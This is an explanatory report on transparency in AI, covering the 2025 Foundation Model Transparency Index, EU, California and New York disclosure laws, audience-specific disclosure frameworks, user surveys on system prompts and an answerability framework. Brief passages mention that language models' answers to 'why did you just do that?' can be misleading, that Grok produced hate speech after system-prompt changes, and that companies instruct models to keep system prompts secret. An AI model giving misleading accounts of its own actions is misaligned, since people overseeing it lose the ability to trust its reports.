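The average score on the Index was 40.69 in 2025, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), IBM is the only company that describes its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it, and the only one that gives outsiders such as auditors access to it.

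The companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, usage and impact. On average, they earned 15% of the points for the properties of their training data, 25% for usage data, 26% for computing power and 29% for impact. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much computing power their final training run used. Ten companies disclosed none of the key information about environmental impact.

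Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only two released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. Only four tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. None adequately disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data, so a bank comparing two models can't tell whether the higher-scoring one is more capable or was trained on the test questions.

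A company can publish its model's weights and still score low on transparency. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all released their weights but averaged 30 points, while Writer kept its weights private and scored 72. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses did best, averaging 68. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers care more about a model's data and risks because they take on those risks when they build a product with it.

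The 2025 edition was still the latest in early December 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a separate publication, repeats that edition's finding that transparency declined in 2025.

### How much transparency fell

The 17-point drop exaggerates the decline, because the 2025 edition measured different things. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers changed, split or merged earlier indicators to make the other 36. Some of these revised indicators became stricter. A developer could once earn a point for a vague description of its model's capabilities, but now has to list the ones it specifically trained the model to have.

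The way the researchers gathered information also lowered the average. A company that writes its own report can disclose facts that were never public. Every company wrote its own in 2024, but only seven did in 2025. Those seven averaged 54 points, while the six that left the report to the Index team averaged 25. Part of this gap probably reflects real secrecy, since a company that refuses to write a report may also be less willing to publish information elsewhere.

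Finally, the Index included different companies, and the four newcomers averaged 21.5 points. Scores for the nine companies included in both years fell by about six points on average, though IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Meta lost 29 and Mistral 37. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%.

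Some companies disclosed less than they had before. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed that training its model had taken 6 × 10²³ calculations and 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours of energy, and had caused 2 to 300 tonnes of carbon emissions. It gave none of these figures for its 2025 model and referred instead to its computing providers' sustainability programmes. It also stopped disclosing the size of its training data.

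OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025. Its system card for GPT-4 explained how reviewers and automated systems detected misuse, and how the company warned, suspended or banned users. The system card for o3 said little about this except that the model could refuse to generate an image. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. Google released its model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments.

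### Why companies withhold information

Companies gave the researchers several reasons for withholding information. For 27 indicators, Anthropic used a standard sentence about protecting its competitive advantages and intellectual property. Google argued that figures on computing power, combined with details of a model's size and design, could reveal trade secrets and help attackers reverse-engineer the model. Wan and colleagues add that copyright lawsuits discourage developers from disclosing their training data.

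They nevertheless regard transparency as largely a matter of choice, because companies in the same industry behave so differently. IBM earned every upstream point, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. IBM's score shows that a developer can disclose such information and stay in business, but a company with a much more expensive model may have more to lose if competitors learn how it was made. IBM estimated that its model had cost about $10 million to build, and the developers thought to use the most computing power are also the most secretive about how much they use.

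Trade secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold data on environmental impact. Google objects that the industry has no standard way to measure it. That is a good reason to agree on a standard, but until then a company could publish its own estimate and explain its method, as Meta did when it reported 1,999 tonnes of emissions from training Llama 4.

### What happens after release

A model card written before release can't describe what people later do with the model. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) examines how 13 organisations document this, including most of the large developers in the Index, Microsoft, Cohere, Stability AI and the Allen Institute for AI. Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports (Smith, 2026, *Report on foundation model impacts released*). They assessed four practices: sharing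 information on usage, supporting research on effects on society, reporting incidents and policy violations, and sharing user feedback.

The best organisations made significant progress on usage information and moderate progress on the other three practices. The other organisations made the least progress on incidents. The public now knows more about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but not how common harm and serious incidents are. For example, developers report child sexual abuse material, but the prevalence of other misuse is unknown. Developers have also warned of risks to entry-level workers in other industries, but have published no research on the possible abuse of workers in their own supply chains.

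These findings are consistent with the low scores for usage and impact in the Index. However, the Index scores what a company discloses at a single point in time, whereas Partnership on AI rates progress over a year, so a company with a low Index score could still be improving quickly.

Partnership on AI is also concerned that voluntary commitments and new laws increasingly direct information to governments confidentially. A regulator may learn of an incident that neither the bank nor its customers hear about.

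### What the law requires

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act gives providers of general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for foundation models, four main duties. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give businesses that build on the model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Only the summary has to be public. Providers of some open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

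Thirteen independent experts, including Rishi Bommasani, who also co-leads the Index, wrote a code of practice that companies can use to show that they comply with the Act. The code encourages companies to consider publishing the information they prepare for the authorities, but cannot force them to. By late 2025, seven of the companies in the Index had signed all of it: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer. xAI had signed part of it, and the other five had signed none of it. Signing is optional, but companies that don't sign must still meet the duties in the Act, which took effect on 2 August 2025, with penalties from 2 August 2026.

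The training summary covers one of the subjects companies disclose least about, and the Index team expects it to raise future scores. Most of the other information goes only to the authorities or to business customers. Mistral, the only EU-based company in the Index, signed the whole code and scored 18. The code appeared too late to affect that score, but Mistral could meet many of the code's obligations without telling the public much more.

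California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU threshold. These developers must publish a report when they release a new model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and the law protects employees who report dangers. Companies may remove trade secrets from what they publish, but they may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

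New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration. The act covers large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) from the news site The Paypers. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois has added a requirement for annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

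The US Congress is considering national rules. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites the FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 House bill whose full title refers to national transparency and independent evaluation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

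The two state laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, focus on severe risks from the most powerful models. They would not require a developer to tell the bank how often its model misreads the statements of self-employed people. A model card could include that error rate, but neither law requires a developer to measure it.

### What a high score can hide

The Index measures whether a company has disclosed something, so a false answer could earn the same point as a true one. Its scorers can judge whether a statement about energy use is specific enough, but they can't check it against the data centre's actual energy use. SB 53's ban on misleading statements gives developers a reason to be accurate, but it covers only catastrophic risk, and someone has to discover that a statement is misleading.

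Under the 2025 rules, a company can earn a point without providing the information if it does not have it and names the party that does. This is fair to a company that depends on a cloud provider, but it can make a score misleading. Writer earned every point for usage data, even though no company published detailed statistics on how much people use its main model. The rule probably explains this, because Writer told the researchers that it lacks important information from the businesses that use its models.

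In 2024, Meta disclosed that it had used 16,000 chips of a particular type. In 2025, it disclosed the type of chip and the total time, 7.38 million hours, but not the number of chips. Wan and colleagues class this as a partial reduction in disclosure, but an engineer could use the hours to estimate the total computation, which for many purposes would be more useful than the number of chips.

Scores also depend on what researchers decide to count. Mamirov and colleagues used criteria that gave extra weight to safety, and scored xAI at about 80% days after the Index gave it 14. The two results don't contradict each other, because Mamirov and colleagues examined Grok 4.1 and the Index examined Grok 3. But a newspaper could cite the first score to call xAI one of the most transparent AI companies, or the second to call it one of the least. The Index also gives every indicator the same weight,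 so disclosing an organisation chart counts as much as disclosing tests for dangerous behaviour. For readers who care about a particular subject, the individual indicators are more useful than the total.

Few end-users know that these documents exist, so the most likely readers are business customers, researchers, journalists and regulators. The bank's technical staff could use two model cards to rule out a model whose developer advises against financial uses or has published no results for different groups. They would still have to test the remaining model on the bank's own files to find out whether it misreads the statements of self-employed applicants.

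## Disclosure fitted to each stakeholder

Even a thorough model card is of little use to a loan applicant. She has probably never heard of model cards, and a table of test scores would not tell her why the bank refused her loan. The bank's technical staff might find the table useful, while an investor in the bank would want to know whether a faulty model could lead to lawsuits. Some people conclude that no single document can serve all three readers, and that an organisation should first work out what each reader has to decide.

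*AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) applies this to companies' reports. Investors decide where to put money, governments what to regulate, and civil society groups what to campaign about. Some readers need information about a model, some about a product built on it, and some about the whole company. Both writers have a professional interest in the argument. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which publishes guidance on disclosure, and the organization is a client of Allison-Hope's.

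There are also reasons to prefer one document for everyone. A company that writes separately for customers, regulators and the public can tell each of them something slightly different, and it has to keep every version up to date. *Transparency of artificial intelligence/machine learning-enabled medical devices* reports on a workshop where researchers wanted information tailored to each group, while several groups wanted a common framework and language. A company could meet both requests by drawing every version from the same records, so that the versions differ in detail but don't contradict each other, though it would still have to work out who its readers are.

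### Sorting people by role

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) sorts people into six roles in relation to a machine learning system, using a loan as one of its examples. It also separates explanations of a system's outputs from information about its workings and training data, because some people need only one.

| Role | In the loan example | What the person wants | What helps |
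|---|---|---|---|
| Creator | The software firm | To improve the model | Explanations and information about the workings |
| Operator | Staff who deal with applicants | To enter the right data and pass on useful results | Explanations, sometimes the workings |
| Executor | Senior staff who set the lending policy | To make good decisions | Explanations |
| Decision-subject | The applicant | To challenge the decision or get a better one | Explanations, sometimes the workings |
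| Data-subject | Past borrowers whose records trained the model | To know how the bank uses their data | Information about the workings and training data |
| Examiner | A regulator or ombudsman | To test or investigate the system | Explanations and information about the workings |

Past borrowers are easy to overlook because the model makes no decisions about them and they may not know it was trained on their records. Suppose the bank deletes one borrower's data at her request. A neural network won't change until someone retrains it, whereas a model that compares each applicant directly with past borrowers will change at once. If the bank only confirms the deletion, she won't know whether the model has changed.

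People in different roles can also have conflicting interests. A bank could explain a refusal by describing a similar borrower who defaulted, but this might reveal that borrower's private affairs to the applicant. Tomsett and colleagues suggest giving each role a different level of access, so that some people never receive explanations of this kind. An examiner needs the most information, including the explanation as it stood when the bank made its decision. That can be very expensive to provide if the model changes continuously.

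Some people do not fit clearly into one role. When a doctor uses AI to recommend a treatment, the executor could be the doctor, who interprets the advice, or the patient, who decides whether to have the treatment. Tomsett and colleagues discussed this case among themselves but did not settle it.

### Separating what people know from what they want

People in the same role can differ widely in what they already understand. One applicant may be a retired credit analyst who could read the bank's technical file, and another may never have borrowed money before. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes people's knowledge separately from their aims.

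"Beyond Expertise and Roles" distinguishes three types of knowledge. *Formal* knowledge comes from studying theory, *instrumental* knowledge from using tools, and *personal* knowledge from experience. Each type can concern machine learning, the subject of the data or the social setting, which gives nine combinations. In lending, for example, a market trader who applies for a loan may know nothing about machine learning but know well that lenders misread seasonal income. She could spot a fault in the model that its developers had missed, even though most typologies treat finding faults as the developers' job.

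People's aims come in three layers. Nearly everyone has the long-term goals of understanding a model and being able to trust it. The second layer has seven more immediate objectives: to improve the model, check that it follows the rules, decide how to act on its output, justify a decision, find out how the model uses their data, learn about the subject, or contest a decision. The third layer consists of specific tasks, such as detecting discrimination, and one task can serve several objectives. A loan applicant might look for discrimination to contest a refusal, and a loan officer might do so to decide whether to rely on the score.

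Suresh and colleagues used these categories to classify 58 papers on interpretability. Improving a model and justifying a decision each appeared in 21 papers, but contesting a decision appeared in only seven and learning how a system uses one's data in six. The sample was not exhaustive, but it suggests that researchers have thought more about the people who build and use models than about the people they are used to judge.

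The framework also sets a demanding standard for explanations. Suresh and colleagues would consider an explanation of a loan decision incomplete if it left out the social background, such as redlining, the practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods, often because of their residents' race. This background matters for judging whether the model is fair, but it would make a letter to the applicant long, and the EU's Court of Justice wants explanations to be concise. The background would fit better in a public report on the model.

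Roles are the more practical starting point for a legislator, because a law has to specify who must give information to whom and cannot depend on what each applicant knows. A designer writing the explanation needs to know more about its readers than their roles.

### Levels that someone can test

Neither typology specifies how much information is enough. The engineering association IEEE has tried to specify this in IEEE 7001, a standard for autonomous systems. It defines these systems broadly enough to include chatbots and loan recommendation systems as well as robots. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, and IEEE (2022) is the final version.

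The standard covers five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5. For every level above 0, an assessor only has to decide whether what the level describes is demonstrably there. The table gives a shortened version, for robots, of the draft's levels for two of the groups.

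| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual that sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident and can play them back |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A log, with dates and times, of sensor inputs, users' commands and the robot's physical actions |
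| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function that explains the robot's last action in text or speech | As level 2, with high-level decisions added and in an open or industry-standard format |
| 4 | A "what would you do if … ?" function | As level 3, plus the reasons for the high-level decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | As level 4, plus tools that help investigators visualise the log |

The levels for investigators are cumulative, but those for users are not, so a designer can offer users an interactive guide instead of a manual. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes five levels for every group, from minimally acceptable to stringent, so the final version may add the top level missing from the users' scale.

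Organisations can use the levels to assess an existing product or to specify a new one. Winfield and colleagues assess a fictional robot teddy bear that recognises faces and talks to children. It reaches levels 1 and 2 for users because it comes with a manual for parents and an interactive online guide. It reaches level 1 for the public because it announces that it is a robot whenever it wakes up, and level 2 for the three expert groups. The bear's original design had no event log, which would have made an accident nearly impossible to investigate. Its makers added one after an ethical risk assessment.

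In the other example, a company plans a vacuum cleaner for hospitals. It decides to log the machine's high-level decisions but not the reasons for them, because the machine has only a few behaviours and doesn't learn. Probably the most useful part of the exercise is that the company has to justify the levels it does not aim for. A bank that did the same would have to explain why it stored each applicant's score but not the factors behind it.

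A system complies with the standard if it reaches only level 1 for a single group, so a manual could be enough. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that it would be misleading to call a system compliant without giving its levels for each group. The standard also lets the organisation choose the levels, which it should base on an ethical risk assessment.

The loan applicant does not really belong to any of the five groups. The loan officer is the user, and the applicant is closest to the general public, whose levels begin with a machine identifying itself and go on to warnings and information about the data it collects. A bank could therefore get a high rating for giving its loan officers a "why" function while offering applicants nothing like it.

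Technology has also made one of the tests easier to pass. In 2021, levels 3 and 4 for users were beyond the state of the art in robotics. Today, almost any language model will answer "why did you just do that?" in fluent English, but the experiments with 18 models showed that the answer can be misleading. Because the standard's definition of transparency requires information to be honest, an assessor who took the definition seriously would have to test the answers as well as check that the function exists.

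### A common vocabulary and a record in two tiers

People can compare disclosures more easily if companies use the same words for the same things. *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (ISO/IEC 12792, 2025) lists and defines "information elements" and relates them to different stakeholders' objectives. It applies to any organisation involved with an AI system, and Europe has adopted it as a regional standard. Researchers have found 947 different section names in AI documentation, a number that might fall if developers used the standard. But a shared vocabulary does not oblige anyone to disclose anything, and ISO charges 181 Swiss francs for the document.

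Under the UK government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, public bodies publish a two-tier record of each relevant tool. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) attributes the standard to the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The first tier is a short summary for the general public of what the tool does and why the organisation uses it, with a contact address. The second tier, for specialists, covers who is responsible for the tool, how it fits into the decision, what staff do, which model and data it uses, and what risks the organisation has found.

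Suppose a council uses a model to decide which housing applications its staff should read first. A tenant could learn from the first tier that the model exists and whom to ask about it. A journalist could learn from the second what data the model uses and whether the council had assessed its effect on disabled people. Because both tiers are public, the tenant can also read the second, or show it to someone who understands it. This avoids the main danger of tailored disclosure, that the organisation decides how much each person deserves to know. The record still wouldn't explain the decision on her own application.

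### Different audiences under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, by contrast, gives different people access to different information. For high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness, the main provisions are as follows.

| Audience | What they receive | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Authorities | Technical documentation of the system | 11 |
| Deployers | Instructions for use | 13 |
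| People subject to a decision | Notice that the deployer is using the system and, on request, an explanation | 26 and 86 |
| The general public | An entry in an EU database, with exceptions for areas such as policing | 49 and 71 |

Article 50 also requires labels and notices for people who interact with an AI system or see AI-generated content, whether or not the system is high-risk. The loan applicant would at least learn from the Article 26 notice that the bank used a model.

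Article 13 requires the software firm to design the system so that its operation is "sufficiently transparent" for deployers, such as the bank, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The firm must also supply instructions that contain the information Article 13 specifies and are concise, complete, correct, clear and understandable to deployers.

| Required content | What the bank might learn |
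|---|---|
| Contact details of the provider and any authorised representative | Whom to call if the scores look wrong |
| Intended purpose | Whether the firm built the model for mortgages or only for small loans |
| Tested and expected accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and what could affect them | How often the model errs, and whether a recession would make it worse |
| Known or foreseeable circumstances, including misuse, that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | That using the score to choose tenants could lead to discrimination |
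| Features that help explain an output, where applicable | Whether the system lists the main factors behind a score |
| Performance for particular people or groups, when appropriate | How often the model misjudges self-employed people |
| Specifications for input data and relevant facts about the training and test data, when appropriate | Whether the model needs a full year of bank statements |
| Information for interpreting the output, where applicable | What a score of 640 means |
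| Changes that the provider planned before the initial assessment | Whether the firm will retrain the model every quarter |
| Measures for human oversight | When a loan officer should check or override a score |
| Computing resources, expected lifetime and maintenance | How often to install updates |
| Ways to collect, store and interpret logs, where relevant | How to retrieve the figures behind an old decision |

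Article 13's list is far more specific than the nine principles of Transparency by Design, and the bank could use it as a checklist. But Article 13 sets no minimum accuracy, and several of the most useful items are qualified by "when appropriate" or "where applicable". A firm that didn't want to publish its error rate for self-employed people could argue that doing so wasn't appropriate. The bank could reply that it will use the model on self-employed people.

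The applicant has no right to see these instructions, but they can still affect her. The bank owes her an explanation under Article 86, and it can hardly give a good one if the software firm did not explain the system to the bank. If the bank builds its own model, it is both provider and deployer, and its lending staff depend on what their colleagues choose to tell them.

None of this applies to credit scoring yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but that year the EU amended the Act to postpone them. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery. Until December 2027, a bank that wants this information from its supplier should require it in the contract.

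### What investors need to know

Investors don't use the model and it makes no decisions about them, so most of the Article 13 list would not interest them. Partnership on AI's *Investors Need Better Information About How Companies are Using AI* argues that financial filings alone give investors too little information about how a company is responding to AI. Investors want to know where the risks are, who is in charge of them and how the company compares with its competitors.

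Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft published in July, uses the accounting concept of materiality to decide what belongs in a report. Information is material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the report's main readers. The draft distinguishes *financial* materiality, which concerns investors and lenders, from *impact* materiality, which concerns readers who want to know how the company affects people, society and the environment.

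Suppose a bank's model wrongly refuses 2,000 self-employed people in a year. The refusals are material to a consumer group because of their effect on those people. They are material to investors if compensation, fines or lost customers could noticeably affect the bank's finances. If the cost were trivial, as it might be for a very large bank, the refusals would still belong in a report on its social impact but not necessarily in its financial accounts.

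Partnership on AI also tells companies to disregard any requirement in a reporting standard if the resulting information would not be material, because long disclosures can hide what matters. It suggests questions under four headings: governance, strategy, the management of risks and impacts, and metrics and targets. A company might report which board members oversee AI, what share of its revenue comes from high-risk uses, and who would pay if a system caused harm. The draft is meant to help companies apply existing sustainability reporting standards, none of which has a section on AI, and it creates no new obligations.

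An annex rates how useful eight types of report are to six audiences. A report is "primary" for an audience that uses it widely, "relevant" for one that often uses it, and "limited" for one in which some members may use it. These are four of the eight report types.

| Report | Investors | Civil society and labour | Regulators | Business customers and developers | Insurers | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
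| Financial filings | Primary | Relevant | Primary | Limited | Primary | Limited |
| Model and system cards | Relevant | Relevant | Primary | Primary | Primary | Primary |
| Voluntary AI reports | Relevant | Primary | Limited | Relevant | Limited | Relevant |
| Incident reports | Limited | Limited | Primary | Primary | Primary | Primary |

The ratings are Partnership on AI's own general analysis, and some are debatable. For example, an investor or campaigner might most need to hear about a serious incident. The ratings also leave out ordinary users and people in the applicant's position.

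The greater weakness of materiality is that the company applies the test itself. If the bank decides that its treatment of self-employed people would not influence anyone's decisions, readers won't know that anything was left out. Article 13 is cruder, since it uses the same list for every high-risk system, but it gives a supplier less room to decide that a subject does not matter.

### Whether stakeholders want different things

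All these schemes are based on the assumption that different groups have different needs. In a rare direct test of this, Smith and colleagues surveyed 400 end-users, builders and policymakers about 13 transparency features. Six were features people might see while using a system, such as sources, plain-language explanations and indications of the system's confidence. The other seven concerned governance, such as independent audits, privacy policies and information about training data.

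Participants rated the importance of each feature from 1 to 5, and said whether an AI tool they used offered it. The researchers converted the average importance to a scale from 0 to 100 and subtracted the percentage of people who said the feature was available. The result is the gap score:

gap = importance (0–100) − availability (% of "yes" among "yes" and "no" answers)

For example, a hypothetical feature has an average rating of 4.6 on a scale of 1 to 5, which converts to 90 on a scale of 0 to 100. Out of 100 people, 40 say their tool has the feature, 40 say it does not, and 20 don't know. Excluding those who don't know, availability is 40 out of 80, or 50%, so the gap between rating and availability is 40 points.

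| | End-users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average importance | 81.9 | 83.7 | 83.2 |
| Average perceived availability | 46.9% | 65.1% | 60.2% |
| Mean gap, according to the text | 35 | 17 | 22 |
| Mean gap, according to a figure caption | 35.6 | 19.4 | 23.0 |
| Say current practice reflects their needs very well | 28% | 53% | 49% |
| Know of or have used system cards | 29% | 73% | 68% |

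The text and the caption give slightly different mean gaps, but the order of the groups is the same in both. The three groups consider transparency about equally important and broadly agree on priorities, with sources and privacy information near the top for all of them. They differ much more in what information they think they are getting: 80% of builders but only 66% of end-users said that privacy information was available. This suggests that the groups don't need entirely different information, and that much of the problem is whether people can find and understand what companies already publish.

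End-users rated information about sources more highly than the other groups did, while policymakers gave higher ratings to information about training data and social impact. About a third of policymakers prioritized knowing whether AI had produced something, compared with 13% to 15% of end-users and builders. Recent AI labeling laws, including Article 50, may therefore reflect policymakers' concerns more than users'.

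The published gaps for governance may be too small because they leave out "don't know" answers. Leaving them out makes sense, since someone who doesn't know whether a feature exists may never have looked for it. But a disclosure does little good if nobody can tell whether it exists. Of the 400 participants, 121 could not say whether independent audits were available and 112 were unsure about training data, compared with 10 to 35 for the features people see during use. In the invented example, counting the 20 unsure people as not having the feature would lower availability to 40% and raise the gap to 50.

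Recruitment is a bigger concern. Most policymakers came through personal contacts, whereas most end-users came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The main text says that most builders came from Prolific too, but an appendix says that most came through the researchers' professional networks. This matters because people who know AI researchers may be unusually well informed about where to find documentation. The groups may also have had different tools in mind when they answered.

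People can also rate everything as important, and no group gave any feature an average below 3.97. The researchers therefore also presented scenarios and looked at which three features people found most useful. In the first scenario, which everyone saw, a chatbot answered a question about the location of the magnetic North Pole, and only 12% of end-users included a statement of the system's limits among their three. When the question was about the causes of a headache that had lasted more than four hours, 44% did.

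Part of this increase may come from the wording. In the first scenario, the statement of limits said that the system was only for "educational study support". In the health scenario, it told people to consult a medical professional, which is more useful advice. But the increase was 32 points, so the situation probably matters too.

Builders changed their priorities too. The share who picked at least one governance feature rose from 56% to 77% when they had to choose a model for a product. Policymakers' choices changed little, perhaps because their scenario involved judging a chatbot's answer rather than making a rule. These results support Suresh and colleagues' view that a role is a poor guide to what someone needs, because the same person wants different information for different tasks.

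### What users want to know about system prompts

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer or deployer gives a language model before a conversation begins. These instructions take priority over the user's requests, and companies can change them in minutes without retraining the model. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok produced hate speech, which the company blamed on unauthorised changes to its system prompt. Most companies keep their system prompts secret, and many instruct their models not to reveal them.

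Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, analysed 1,309 system prompts and then surveyed 109 users. They explained what system prompts were and showed participants real examples before asking for their views. 68% definitely wanted some transparency about the prompts, and another 21% wanted it in certain situations, such as when the system gave medical or legal advice. The most popular form of disclosure was the complete prompt (27%), followed by a summary (23%).

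When shown general objections to publishing system prompts, 73% of participants accepted security risks as a valid concern and 57% accepted misuse as one. Most still wanted transparency. The 89% total probably overstates demand among the general public, because almost half of the participants used AI at least once a day and the examples may have made participants more curious than other people would be.

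What people wanted depended on what they were doing, as in the survey by Smith and colleagues. The most popular choice was the complete prompt for the settings menu (47%) and a summary for the start of a new chat (39%). More than half also wanted to see information about the prompt when they first used a system and again whenever the company updated it.

A company could follow these preferences quite cheaply by showing a short summary at the start, keeping the full text in the settings and announcing any changes. If Neumann and colleagues' participants are right about the security risks, the company might have to withhold a few passages, such as instructions for detecting misuse, but it could tell users that it had done so and why.

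## Transparency as the ability to answer a stakeholder's questions

A bank could publish everything that people ask for in surveys and still be unable to tell a loan applicant whether it had used her shopping habits against her. In *Transparency as Answerability*, Mattias Brännström, Themis Dimitra Xanthopoulou and Lili Jiang of Umeå University in Sweden define transparency by such questions instead of by a list of documents. They consider a system transparent to people in a particular role to the degree that its structure contains the information needed to settle the questions those people legitimately ask, a property they call *answerability*.

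### Explanations as answers

In the philosophy of science, Bas van Fraassen (1980) argued in *The Scientific Image* that an explanation is an answer to a why-question. The same wording can express different questions, depending on the *topic* (the fact to explain), the *contrast class* (the alternatives the person has in mind) and the *relevance relation* (the kind of reason the person wants). For example, someone who asks why Adam ate the apple may wonder why he did not choose a pear, and it would help to tell them that Eve offered him an apple. If they wonder why he did not refuse it, they need to know his motives.

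A rejected job candidate who asks "why?" may want to know why someone else got the job, or why the employer rejected her before the interview and not after it. If the employer guesses wrong about which she means, it can give her a true answer that doesn't help her.

Van Fraassen also compares the quality of answers, and one of his examples shows what information a good answer can require. A university rejects Janet, and it admits a smaller share of women than of men overall. Each department admits men and women at about the same rate, but women tend to apply to the departments that reject more people. Janet's sex therefore seems to help explain her rejection only until we know that she applied to study history. The university can discover this only if it keeps admission figures by department. Answerability concerns whether the system holds the information for any answer at all, which is a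 separate question from van Fraassen's about which answer is best.

Designers of explainable AI also use questions as a starting point. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, turned users' needs into a bank of typical questions and used it in interviews with 20 design practitioners who worked on AI products. Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, then proposed a process in which designers use people's questions to identify user needs, choose an explanation technique, design the interface and evaluate the result. They demonstrated it on a system that predicts adverse events in healthcare.

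A bank that followed this process might learn that applicants mostly ask what would change the decision, and so choose counterfactual explanations. But an explanation technique can produce a plausible answer even when the system doesn't support one. If the designers first checked whether each question was answerable, they would know which ones they could answer truthfully and which would require a change to the system.

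### Drawing a map of a decision

The formal account represents a decision process as an *information network*. A *site* is a piece or store of information, such as an applicant's income or credit score. A *channel* is a step, carried out by software or a person, that turns some information into other information. In the loan example, the income, debts and repayment record are sites. The scoring model is a channel that turns them into the score, and another channel compares the score with the cut-off to produce the decision. Information only flows forwards, so no step can feed into an earlier one.

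*Refinement* means making the network more specific without contradicting it. A rough map of the bank's process might have a single channel called "assess the applicant". A refined map would split that channel into checking the form, calculating the score and applying the cut-off. The rough map is enough to answer questions about what the bank does, and each refinement makes it possible to answer more detailed questions about how the bank does it.

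The researchers applied this to a municipality that was considering an AI recruitment tool. *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) describes the method of the same assessment in more detail. The researchers interviewed staff of the municipality (the deployer) and of the company that makes the tool (the provider), and read both organisations' documents. They then mapped the existing hiring process and the tool separately, and joined the two maps in different ways to see what would change.

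The tool has two main components. A chat program asks each candidate questions and records the answers. A scoring component then rates each answer separately, using fixed rules for some questions and language models for others, and ranks the candidates by their total weighted scores. The municipality and the provider together write an interview template that sets the questions, the scoring methods and the weights. For a minority of candidates, outsourced human assessors do the scoring instead of the software.

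### When a question is settled

The framework represents questions using inquisitive semantics, a theory of meaning that covers questions as well as statements. A question is a set of *alternatives*, each containing all the possible systems in which a particular answer is true. What we know about the real system rules out some of these possibilities, and the question is settled when all the remaining ones fall within one alternative.

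The question "Is the CV used in scoring?" has two possible answers, depending on whether any path leads from the CV to the score. The map of the tool shows no such path, because the developers deliberately excluded CVs, so the answer is no.

The question "Is scoring automatic?" has no such answer. The map contains automated paths and a human one, and the provider's documentation explains how the system chooses between them, but recruiters' results do not show which path a candidate took. This matters because the software rates each answer separately, while a human assessor reads the whole interview, so a bad early answer can affect the marks for later ones. Two candidates with the same score may therefore have been assessed quite differently. According to Brännström and colleagues, the provider's system contained information about which path each candidate took, so the provider only had to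 show it to recruiters.

The question "How does free-text scoring work?" is harder to answer, because the map shows only the label of a language model between a candidate's written answer and its score. The researchers may not have had enough detail to fill this in, or the model may be so opaque that there is little more to draw.

Other questions are about a particular candidate, so answering them requires a *trace*, a record of what happened at every site during one run (similar to Creel's run transparency). The trace includes the candidate's answers. If she asks what she would have scored with a different answer, someone with access to the scoring component could enter that answer and run the component again. Whether this happens depends on who has access and whether they are willing.

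### A correction to the formal conditions

The paper states exact conditions for settling a question. Let P be the set of systems that fit what we know, and let A₁, A₂ and so on be the question's alternatives.

| Result | Condition in the paper |
|---|---|
| P fits the question's assumptions | P lies inside the union of all the alternatives |
| The question is at least partly settled | P is also smaller than that union, and does not lie wholly inside the overlap that all the alternatives share |
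| The question is fully settled | P lies inside exactly one alternative |

The paper's proof of the last condition assumes that if P lies inside one alternative, it excludes all the others. That is true only if the alternatives never overlap, but the condition for partial settling explicitly allows overlap.

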